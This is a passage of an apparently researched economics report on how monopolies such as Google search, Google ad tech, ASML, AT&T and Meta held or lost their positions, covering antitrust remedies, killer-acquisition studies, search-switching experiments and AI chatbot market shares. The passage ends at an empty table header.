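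Most people use whichever search engine comes with their browser or phone. In 2021 Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion to be their default search engine, almost four times as much as all its other search costs combined. These contracts covered about half of US searches, including those made in Apple's Safari browser. Another 20 percent came from copies of Google's Chrome browser that people downloaded themselves.

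Google's first licence with Apple let Apple offer other search engines. In 2005 Google, worried that Yahoo might replace it, began sharing advertising revenue with Apple in return for exclusivity. Apple asked in 2009 and 2012 to be free to choose other defaults and still receive a share of the revenue, and Google refused. Google also required makers of Android phones to install its search box and Chrome in order to get its app store, which they could hardly do without.

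A hypothetical example shows why the exclusivity condition matters more than the payment. Suppose Google pays a browser company $1 billion a year, and a rival wants to be the default only in private browsing mode, which accounts for 10 percent of searches. If Google paid per search, the browser company would lose $100 million by accepting the rival. If Google's payment requires exclusivity, the company would lose the whole $1 billion, so the rival would have to pay ten times as much for the same searches.

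Defaults also brought Google data. A search engine records which results people click on and how soon they come back, and uses this to improve its rankings. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of such data, which Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect. Mehta found that even a small amount of extra data can noticeably improve a small search engine. This fits the diminishing returns to data described earlier, so diverting searches to Google probably hurt its rivals' quality more than it helped Google's.

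The contracts also discouraged new competitors. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60 percent of queries without outside help. It closed within four years, partly because it could not get good distribution. Investors called search a "no fly zone". Google's payments to Apple, which reached $20 billion in 2022, gave Apple a strong reason not to build its own search engine.

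### Whether Google won on merit

Google's appeal rests on the claim that it earned its position. Google argues that it prevailed "fair and square" and that no finding shows its customers would have chosen a rival without the contracts, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In the filing quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*, Google says Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" it because it was best for their users and earned them the most.

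The court's own figures give this argument some support. The contracts and downloaded copies of Chrome covered about 70 percent of searches, and Google's share of all searches was 89 percent. Even if Google received every search those defaults covered, it must also have received at least 19 of the remaining 30 percentage points, or about 63 percent of the searches they did not cover. Many people had also gone to the trouble of downloading Chrome.

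However, people may have preferred Google partly because years of default traffic had improved its results, or because they were used to it from their phones. The Justice Department argues that even a company with the best product is not allowed to stop its rivals from improving theirs. Mehta found that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly, but not that they were the only reason for it. Neither side's account explains the whole 90 percent share. The later experiment, in which researchers paid people to try another search engine, is better evidence of how much the defaults matter.

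### The 2025 search remedies

Mehta issued a remedies opinion in September 2025 and a final judgment that December. Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes the result as a six-year framework. Its main rules are:

- **Defaults:** Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year and to choose a different one for, say, private browsing.
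- **Data:** Google must give qualified competitors a single copy of certain data from its search index, and some of the data it collects from users.
- **Search results and advertisements:** Google must supply both to qualified competitors for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its queries, and the limit then falls.

The government also wanted Google to sell Chrome. Mehta refused because the causal link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly was too weak to justify a sale. He was following the principle from the Microsoft case that more drastic remedies need stronger proof of causation. In a passage quoted by MLex, Mehta wrote that Google "did not use" Chrome to impose illegal restraints.

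The government's request to ban payments for defaults was harder to decide. Mehta accepted that a ban could stimulate competition and that, without one, partners would tend to stay with Google because it could pay more. But he thought a ban might also harm the partners, and through them the markets for phones and browsers. He could not predict whether this would happen, but he considered the risk reason enough to refuse the ban, and offered to reconsider if competition did not recover.

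Generative AI made Judge Mehta more willing to let the payments continue. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025). No witness at the 2023 trial described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing did. AI companies also had more money to compete for defaults than traditional search engines did.

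The same reasoning broadened other parts of the judgment. The limits on exclusive contracts also cover Google's AI products, and AI companies that plan to compete in search can obtain Google's data and search results. Mehta wanted to prevent Google from controlling the AI market with the methods it had used in search.

### Critics of the remedies and the pending appeals

Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, thinks that the remedies are far too weak for the offence, that companies as rich as Apple and Samsung would manage without Google's money, and that the judge gave too much weight to a supposed threat from AI. State governments told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

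The private browsing example shows why this objection matters. Under the new rules, the rival has to offer the browser company a little over $100 million instead of a little over $1 billion. But if the rival has fewer advertisers and can earn only $60 million from those searches, Google will still win. The data and advertising rules are supposed to raise the rival's earnings, though perhaps not before the judgment expires.

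Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* gives another reason to doubt the remedies. It predicts that few firms will want to build a conventional search engine now, even with Google's data. If so, the judgment may have little effect on Google's old market, whatever happens to the payments.

Google filed its appeal in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed over the payment ban. The Justice Department argues that a court must first determine what would restore competition, and may consider harm to Google's partners only when choosing between effective remedies. It also warns that Google could use its monopoly profits to defeat AI competitors before the court reconsiders. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but no date had been set by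 21 October, according to the government's brief of that day.

### The advertising technology order

In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised some of the technology that websites use to sell advertising space. Google owned AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for the space, and DFP, a tool that websites use to manage it. Google had paid its search partners, but it got websites to use DFP by making it a condition of full access to AdX, which they needed to reach many advertisers. Brinkema found that this forced websites to use DFP even if they thought another tool was better.

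The government asked for a break-up, but Brinkema's order, released in September 2026, kept the business intact and imposed rules on its conduct. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) lists the main rules. AdX must send live bids to competing tools, and both products must work with Prebid, an open-source system for such auctions. Google must also share data and stop favouring its own products in the bidding.

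Officials called this a victory but did not rule out an appeal over the break-up. US antitrust agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In one of them, the case against Meta over its acquisitions, the government lost outright.

### ASML and the machine nobody else can build

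ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Its monopoly depends more on the product itself than the other monopolies in this section do. To make EUV light, the machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and directs the light with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

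ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over about 17 years. Much of the skill belongs to its suppliers, especially the German companies Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. A competitor would have to design the machine and find or train equally good suppliers. Its only potential customers would be a handful of chipmakers, which already know how to use ASML's machines.

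Large chipmakers backed ASML, the leader in lithography, though large customers can sometimes keep a second supplier alive. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy shares in ASML and contribute €1.38 billion to its research. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which had once led the market, dropped out of EUV because of its cost and difficulty.

Governments affected the outcome. In the 1990s, US officials let ASML join a research programme based on work at national laboratories but kept Nikon and Canon out. Export controls now stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. The controls cost ASML sales and give China a strong reason to develop its own machines. By 2025, a Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

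### What the five monopolies have in common

Each company had a good product early, and what other people contributed made that product harder to replace. Programmers wrote software for Windows, and IBM's customers wrote their own software for its machines. Google's users supplied data, and ASML's suppliers spent decades learning to make parts for a single kind of machine. A challenger had to reproduce these contributions as well as the product.

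Contracts and legal protection mattered most when challengers depended on one route to customers, such as AT&T's long-distance lines or the default setting on a phone. Courts can also remove these advantages more easily than they can remove know-how or a large collection of software. Cancelling ASML's contracts, for example, would not enable Nikon to build an EUV machine.

Except for ASML, whose most likely challenger is a direct copy of its product, these companies faced their most serious threats from products that did not have to replace theirs immediately. MCI at first sold only private lines between two cities, and people could use Netscape's browser on Windows. This is the indirect entry that Bresnahan and Greenstein found in computing.

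Each monopoly also covered a single market and operated under a working legal system. IBM's dominance in mainframes did not give it control of the PC market, and Microsoft's dominance in PC operating systems did not carry over to phones. These companies relied on courts to enforce their patents and contracts, and had to obey those courts when they lost. Even AT&T, which had about a million employees at the time, agreed to break itself up.

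## Buying challengers: what the acquisition data show

AT&T and IBM both bought competitors. A leader can also buy a start-up before it has a product to sell, and can often offer more than the start-up would be worth on its own.

Suppose one company sells the only drug for a disease and earns $500 million a year from it. A start-up is testing a similar drug. Finishing development would cost the equivalent of $60 million a year, and once both drugs were on sale, competition would leave each company with $150 million a year.

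- Value of the project to the start-up: 150 − 60 = $90 million a year
- Incumbent's loss if the new drug reaches the market: 500 − 150 = $350 million a year

Both companies gain from a sale at any price between these two figures. The incumbent must then decide whether to finish the drug. If selling both drugs would raise its total profit by $40 million, to $540 million, but finishing the new one would cost $60 million, it drops the project. The incumbent therefore buys the start-up to pre-empt competition, then abandons the drug because of the replacement effect.

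The incentive is much weaker if the incumbent already has competitors. Suppose five companies sell similar drugs and earn $120 million a year each, and a sixth drug would cut that to $100 million. The project is then worth $40 million a year to the start-up, but stopping it would save any one incumbent only $20 million, so none of them would buy the start-up just to shut it down.

### Drug projects that stopped after a purchase

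Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, argued that Questcor had bought the drug to protect its monopoly.

To find out how common this is, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (*Killer Acquisitions*, 2021) followed 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010. Other companies later acquired the developers of 22 percent of them. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. Two blood pressure drugs that work in different ways would not count.

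After a purchase, overlapping projects had a 13.4 percent chance of showing any development activity in a given year, compared with 17.5 percent for other acquired projects, a reduction of 23.4 percent. The two groups had progressed at similar rates before the purchases. The reduction was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and in cases where the buyer's own patent had a long time to run, which is when a buyer has the most to lose.

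Buyers do not announce that they intend to kill a project, so Cunningham and colleagues had to infer the number of killer acquisitions. They assumed that a fraction *n* of overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions, with no chance of further development, and that the rest progressed like other acquired projects:

$$13.4\% = n \times 0 + (1 - n) \times 17.5\%$$

This gives *n* = 23.4 percent, the share of overlapping acquisitions that were killer acquisitions. Since 22.7 percent of acquired projects overlapped, killer acquisitions made up about 5.3 percent of all acquisitions. The estimate rises to 7.4 percent if the benchmark is the progress of projects that nobody acquired. These estimates imply 46 to 63 killer acquisitions a year.

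Three findings are good evidence that some buyers bought companies in order to shut down their projects. Buyers paid no less for overlapping targets than for others, so it is unlikely that they were just picking up failing companies cheaply. They are also unlikely to have been after the scientists, because only 22 percent of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did then patented less. Finally, purchases of overlapping targets clustered just below the price at which companies had to notify the antitrust agencies. The total effect was modest, though. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that preventing killer acquisitions would increase the number of drug projects that continue by about 4 percent.

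### Why software is different

A drug company that buys a rival's project also gets its patents, and anyone developing a replacement must start years of trials. Software is easier to imitate. CGO's *Are Killer Acquisitions A Threat* (2023), from a US policy research centre, cites Google building Docs and Meta adding Reels, its short-video feature. Shutting down one start-up may achieve little if another can soon offer the same thing. People can also use several social media apps at once, whereas a patient usually takes only one drug of a given kind.

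Researchers also have more trouble recognising a killed product in software than in pharmaceuticals. Drug projects pass through recorded stages whoever owns them, but an app can disappear while the buyer uses its code and engineers to improve another product. Cunningham and colleagues expect acqui-hires, purchases made mainly to hire staff, to be less common in pharmaceuticals than in many other industries.

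### What the largest platforms bought and closed

The FTC examined 616 purchases that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them to the antitrust agencies. Sixty-five percent of them cost between $1 million and $25 million. More than three-quarters of the contracts barred founders and key employees from competing with the buyer. A purchase can therefore remove future challengers even if the start-up's current product is no threat.

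Bottan and Gautier (2025), in *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, traced what happened to 327 companies that the same five firms bought between 2015 and 2021. Microsoft and Apple differed most in these outcomes.

| Fate of the acquired product | All five firms | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still sold under its own name | 19% | 27% | 5% |
| Part of another product | 12% | 17% | 3% |
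| Disappeared without an announcement | 48% | 33% | 72% |
| Closed with an announcement | 13% | 16% | 12% |
| Unknown | 9% | 6% | 8% |

About 61 percent of the products had disappeared, but most of these cases do not look like killer acquisitions. Bottan and Gautier searched the announced closures for cases where the buyer already had a similar product and closed the acquired one in the same calendar year or the next. They found nine, about 3 percent of the purchases. The true number could be higher, because this check leaves out the 156 products that disappeared without an announcement, or lower, because a buyer may close a duplicate product simply to save money. Toulouse School of Economics' *Killer acquisitions in digital markets may be more hype than reality* quotes an even lower estimate of about 1 in 175, based on *Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021), an earlier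 study of 175 purchases by the same firms.

Products from AI companies were discontinued more often. *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) reports that of 56 AI companies the five firms bought between 2015 and 2021, 46 had their products discontinued. Bottan and Gautier think the buyers mostly wanted the technology and the staff. If so, these purchases would be less sinister than buying a drug project to shut it down, but the leader still gains expertise that a challenger would have needed.

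### Whether purchases discourage new start-ups

Some venture capitalists say that large platforms are surrounded by a "kill zone" where start-ups cannot raise money, even though the prospect of a sale to a rich buyer should make a start-up more valuable. In *Kill Zone*, Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan (2020) offer an explanation based on early adopters.

Suppose adapting an app to a new platform costs a developer $50,000 and brings in $30,000 a year. If the platform stays independent for five years, the developer adapts the app because it will bring in $150,000. If the developer expects the leading platform to buy the new one after a year and make every existing app work with it, adapting early brings in only $30,000, so the developer does better to wait. With fewer apps, the new platform attracts fewer users, and the leader can buy it for less. The expected price may then be too low to justify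 starting the company.

Zingales and colleagues examined nine software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million each. Over the three years after a purchase, venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by over 40 percent relative to software as a whole, and the number of funding deals fell by over 20 percent on the same measure. Investment did not fall in this way after 178 large software acquisitions by other companies.

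Nine purchases by two buyers are a small sample. Relative funding was also declining before the purchases, so Google and Facebook may have bought companies in areas that investors were already beginning to leave. Zingales and colleagues say it would be premature to base policy on their results. However, *Killers on the Road of Emerging Start-ups*, which uses data on 742 product markets from 2003 to 2021, also found that entry and venture funding fell after technology giants bought companies.

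Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Signaling Value of Technology Venture Acquisitions*. They compared the business areas of US start-ups bought between 2014 and 2016 with those of similar start-ups that stayed independent. Average venture investment tripled in areas with an acquisition, apparently because investors take a purchase as a sign that an area is promising. The effect was not significantly different when the buyer was one of the five largest platforms. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have consulted for companies in the data.

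Jin and colleagues also cite two studies of the largest platforms. One found more venture investment after the platforms' acquisitions, and the other found no fall in start-up entry. A third study they cite, by Luise Eisfeld, estimated that banning acquisitions of start-ups would reduce entry into business software by 8 to 20 percent.

The results may differ partly because Zingales and colleagues studied only very large purchases by two consumer platforms, while Jin and colleagues mostly studied ordinary purchases by other companies. A kill zone could exist around a few dominant platforms even if acquisitions encourage start-ups in general.

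More start-ups also do not necessarily mean more threats to the leader. Kevin Bryan and Erik Hovenkamp argue in a theoretical paper that start-ups hoping for a sale will develop technology that helps the leader extend its lead rather than helping a weaker competitor catch up. If so, banning acquisitions could reduce the number of start-ups and still make leaders less secure.

### Acquisitions and the fall in turnover

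Leaders have become harder to displace since about 2000. Bessen doubts that looser merger review is the reason, because dominant firms have bought companies at a lower rate since the late 1990s.

The largest technology firms are also buying fewer companies. Bottan and Gautier count 153 purchases by the five firms in 2015–2017 and 47 between 2022 and July 2025. Purchases of companies at most three years old with no more than 50 employees fell from 62 to 5.

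These counts are good evidence that acquisitions are not the general explanation for the fall in turnover, especially since turnover fell in many industries that have no digital platforms. A particular leader may still owe its position to one or two acquisitions.

### Instagram, WhatsApp and the case against Meta

In 2012, Facebook (now Meta) paid $1 billion for Instagram, which had 13 employees. Two years later it bought WhatsApp for $22 billion. According to NewsNation's *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*, the two apps helped the company move from desktop computers to phones and stay popular with younger people. Meta therefore survived the shift to smartphones, which ruined Nokia, partly by buying companies that had started on phones. It also tried and failed to buy Snapchat.

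The FTC had allowed both purchases, but in December 2020 it sued to undo them. It claimed that Meta had illegally preserved a monopoly in "personal social networking" (apps for keeping up with friends and family) by buying potential competitors. Judge James Boasberg let the case proceed in 2022 but warned that the agency might face "a tall task" in proving its claims, according to JD Supra's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*.

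Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, regardless of its position when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Boasberg rejected the FTC's market definition, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. Once he included them, the FTC could not show that Meta had monopoly power. He called TikTok Meta's "fiercest rival" (Vasant, 2025, *US FTC loses monopoly suit seeking Instagram, WhatsApp split from Meta*).

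Boasberg relied partly on what people did when they could not use one of the apps. Kellogg Hansen (2025), a law firm that represented Meta, lists field experiments, service outages and India's ban on TikTok as evidence that users move between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Meta's apps had also become more like TikTok. In an appeal filing quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta says friends now account for less than 15 percent of posts in Facebook's feed and 5 percent in Instagram's.

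The purchases may still have harmed competition, despite the ruling. An independent Instagram might have become a serious competitor years before TikTok did, or it might have faded, and nobody can know which. But the case shows that a leader can buy two of its most promising challengers and still face a strong new one within a few years.

The FTC appealed, and in October 2026 it was still urging the appeals court in Washington to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce has backed Meta.

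### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Large AI companies have obtained much of what buying a start-up would give them by licensing its models and hiring its staff instead. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the AI start-up Inflection a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Because the larger company acquires no shares, such a deal may escape merger review.

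Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. The European Commission and Germany's competition authority also regarded the deal as a merger, but concluded they had no power to review it.

Databases of company purchases may leave out deals like these, which can make acquisition counts misleading. But these deals cannot explain most of the fall in start-up purchases, because the fall began years before them. The five largest firms bought 27 young start-ups in 2015, and only 24 between 2018 and mid-2025.

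A start-up's product can also survive after its leaders leave. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Within days another AI start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the coding tool and the remaining staff.

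## What happened when an incumbent's advantage was removed

When a regulator, a court or researchers remove one of a leader's advantages for some people, countries or technologies but not for similar ones, the difference between the two groups shows roughly how much that advantage mattered.

### Paying people to leave Google

The closest thing to a laboratory test of removing an incumbent's advantage involves Google's position as the default search engine, which a US court found had helped it keep its monopoly. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in early 2024 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of the 1,461 people who stayed for the full two months, about 96 percent used Google at the start. The researchers randomly assigned these Google users to groups.

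| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's later share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | Asked which search engine they wanted as their default, and helped them set it | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default change | Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

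The last column covers everyone in each group, including people who turned down the money.

Making people choose a search engine changed very little, because nearly all of them chose Google. Using Bing for two weeks made a large difference. The switch bonus group eventually faced the same choice as the active choice group, so the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two groups must come from the switch bonus group's experience with Bing. In an exit survey of people who had kept Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

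The additional 18 points in the default change group probably come mostly from inattention. These people had also tried Bing, but nobody asked them to choose again. Among those still using Bing at the end, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that switching was too much effort, while 38 percent wanted to keep it.

People differed greatly in how much they cared which search engine they used. Offering them $1 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks gave Bing 31 percent of searches during that period. Offering $25 raised that only to 74 percent, so a substantial minority would not give up Google even for that amount.

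Allcott and colleagues then used these results to simulate the US desktop market, counting only Google and Bing.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Users of Google's Chrome browser must choose a search engine | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
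| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users must choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Everyone pays attention, can switch at no cost and knows how good both products are | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

Without any of these barriers, Google would still keep about three-quarters of the market, which supports its claim that most people prefer it. But Bing's share would more than double, from 11 to 24 percent. On this evidence, the default protects Google mainly by keeping people from ever trying Bing. Making Bing the default would cut Google's share much further, but many inattentive users would then end up using a search engine they like less.

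The result for data suggests that the data sharing the court ordered in 2025 may have little effect. From Bing's records, the researchers estimate that with access to Google's data, people would click Bing's top result in 24.8 percent of searches, up from 23.5 percent. They call this part of the study speculative, and they could not measure precisely how much users care about quality. When they secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, Bing's share fell by 3.4 points, but the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. Bing also already has a great deal of data, so a start-up might benefit much more.

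The participants were paid survey takers and were better educated than the average American. They also used desktop computers, and switching may be harder on a phone. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a similar experiment that includes iPhones.

### Choice screens in Europe

European regulators tried active choice on a much larger scale when they required Microsoft, from 2010, to show Windows users in Europe a menu of browsers. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, compared Europe with other rich countries and found that the menu reduced Internet Explorer's market share by only about 2 percentage points. The browser was losing users to Firefox and Chrome almost everywhere, so looking at Europe alone would greatly overstate the menu's effect.

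In 2020 Google began showing a menu of search engines on new Android phones in Europe. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, had predicted from tests of such menus in the US, the UK and Australia that Google's mobile share would fall by 16 to 22 percent (*Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%*). It fell by less than 1 percentage point, according to Decarolis, Li and Paternollo's *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2025). DuckDuckGo had assumed that every smartphone user would see the menu, but this explains only part of the difference. In a 2023 version of their paper, Decarolis and colleagues estimated that showing the menu on all Android devices would have reduced Google's share by about 3 points. People in a test probably also consider a menu more carefully than people trying to set up a new phone.

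Google lost over 10 points in both Russia and Turkey, but neither country simply added a choice screen. Russia also ended Google's exclusive deals with phone makers, and it showed the choice screen on existing phones as well as new ones. The only alternatives to Google on that screen were Yandex, a popular Russian search engine, and Mail.ru. Turkey had no choice screen. It made Google let phone makers pick the default, and Huawei, a major seller there, picked Yandex. Vasquez Duque therefore objects to treating either country as evidence for choice screens. The Turkish case looks much more like the group in the search experiment whose default was changed.

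The European Union's Digital Markets Act extended choice screens to iPhones in March 2024. Vasquez Duque estimates that the law reduced Google's share of searches by about 0.6 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 percentage points in roughly the first year.

A later study seems to contradict this. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of daily Firefox users in 27 EU countries and 43 others. From 15 months after the law took effect, the number in the EU was 113 percent higher on iPhones and 12 percent higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

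Both findings can be right, because Firefox has few mobile users. If one iPhone user in 200 uses Firefox, doubling that number takes only half a percentage point from all other browsers. In addition, the iPhone's default browser is Safari, so someone who switches from it to Firefox doesn't change Chrome's total.

The way companies introduced the browser choice screens seems to have mattered a lot. Apple showed its screen to existing iPhone users, whereas Android phones mostly showed one only when they were new. Apple later removed the option to postpone the choice and gave the chosen browser Safari's place in the row of icons at the bottom of the screen. Akesson and colleagues cannot tell which of these design differences mattered. The increase in Firefox use on iPhones grew from about 12 percent in the first month to about 64 percent by the eleventh, so an early evaluation would have missed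 most of it.

### Telephones: numbers, patents and customers

Like a choice screen, letting customers keep their telephone number makes switching easier. Until 1993, an American business that left its telephone company had to give up its toll-free number, which might be printed in every catalogue it had sent out. Regulators then made these numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T began accepting lower profit margins on toll-free service as the date approached. Counting only the customers who left would miss this effect, because a leader can keep its customers by charging them less.

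In 1956, AT&T's Bell System settled an antitrust suit over telephone equipment by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other companies. To measure how much later innovation built on each group, it compared how often later patents cited them.

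In the 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation based on Bell's patents rose 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies. But the final version reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit targeted.

The likely reason is that Bell's local companies ran most of the country's telephone lines and bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer. A newcomer could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone exchange but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Makers of hearing aids or computers did not have this problem.

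The 1984 break-up removed this barrier by separating the local companies from the rest of Bell. The local companies had to give all long-distance carriers equal access to their lines, and they could not make equipment themselves. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) cites research showing that Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

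Innovation now increased in telecommunications too. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared fields where Bell had been active with similar fields where it had not. They estimate that American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than they otherwise would have, or about 1,065 more. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 31 percent.

Bell produced no fewer important patents after the break-up, which many people had feared would ruin Bell Laboratories, the research centre that invented the transistor. Bell's total patenting fell by about 24 percent, but other companies' gains in patenting were about ten times as large as Bell's loss.

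A company can file more patents without inventing more, but research spending in the industry also rose, which makes this a less likely explanation for the increase in patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that oil-related patents rose by about 15 percent after the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil had used its control of oil transport much as Bell used its control of local lines. These are only two break-ups, and each changed several things at once, so it is hard to say whether a milder remedy, such as equal access alone, would have worked as well.

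### Why some changes had larger effects

Market share shifted most when someone other than the ordinary user made the decision. In Turkey a phone maker decided, and after 1984 the purchasing departments of a few regional telephone companies did. They had a lot of money at stake and reason to compare suppliers. The European menus left the decision to millions of people, most of whom either liked the leader's product or had never tried another.

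A change also had little effect if no strong rival was ready to benefit. Decarolis and colleagues conclude that a menu of search engines can do little to affect competition unless it includes a rival that is similar in quality or willing to invest in the local market. Yandex met this condition in Russia, but Google's competitors in most of Europe did not.

Studies that remove one barrier at a time can understate how much the barriers matter together. In the search simulation, Google's share doesn't fall if everyone pays attention and can switch freely but their beliefs about Bing don't change. It falls by 9 percentage points if people learn how good Bing is but still don't pay attention. If both things happen, it falls by 13 points, because some people would switch only if they both knew how good Bing was and got around to changing their settings. Similarly, free licences to Bell's patents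 did little for rival equipment makers while Bell controlled their customers.

Most of these studies also cover short periods. The search experiment lasted two months, and the data on the Digital Markets Act cover less than two years. A rival that gains a few percent of the market may need much longer to turn the extra revenue into a better product.

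## The AI market since 2022: who leads and how often the lead changes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it has been the most widely used AI chatbot since. Over roughly the same period, the lead in measured capability has passed between companies nine times. How secure AI leaders look therefore depends on whether one measures users, revenue, model quality or the chips that run the models.

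### Two estimates of ChatGPT's share

The data firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the AI assistant market at the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude had 10.3 percent (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*, 2026). ChatGPT had held more than half until January. But another firm, Graphite, estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent in September and that each rival had less than 10 percent (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

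The two firms counted different things. Sensor Tower's shares match its figures for monthly users, which were 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day and opens Gemini once a month would count equally for both. Graphite counted sessions, meaning website visits and uses of the app, so heavy users count for more. Dividing Graphite's sessions by Sensor Tower's users gives about 56 sessions a month per ChatGPT user and at most 16 per Gemini or Claude user. The comparison is rough because the user figures are from May and the session figures are from September.

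Graphite also covered only six chatbots and left out Meta AI, but this explains much less of the difference. Even if Sensor Tower had counted only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, ChatGPT's share would have been 55 percent.

The market is highly concentrated by either measure, with a Herfindahl index above 3,000 for users and above 6,500 for sessions. The session figures suggest that ChatGPT's users have a strong habit, but the user figures suggest that many people have at least tried a rival. In the search engine experiment, lack of experience with Bing did much to protect Google.

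### Revenue

The company with the most users doesn't necessarily earn the most. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese summary of Sensor Tower's report, says that 13 percent of Anthropic's users pay for a subscription, the highest rate in the industry. If that holds worldwide, ChatGPT's lead in subscribers must be smaller than its 4.5-to-1 lead in users.

Sensor Tower expected people to spend over $4.2 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from $1.83 billion a year earlier. These figures leave out businesses that pay to build a model into their own software. Google is even harder to compare, because Gemini also helps it sell advertising, cloud services and phones.

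Investors did not expect OpenAI's larger audience to shut Anthropic out of the market. Grogan (2026) reports in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026. But a valuation is a forecast, and some of the investors also sell Anthropic its computing power.

### Which company had the best model

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one capability index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table shows which company had the best released model, based on Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

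| Lead began | Company | Model that took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
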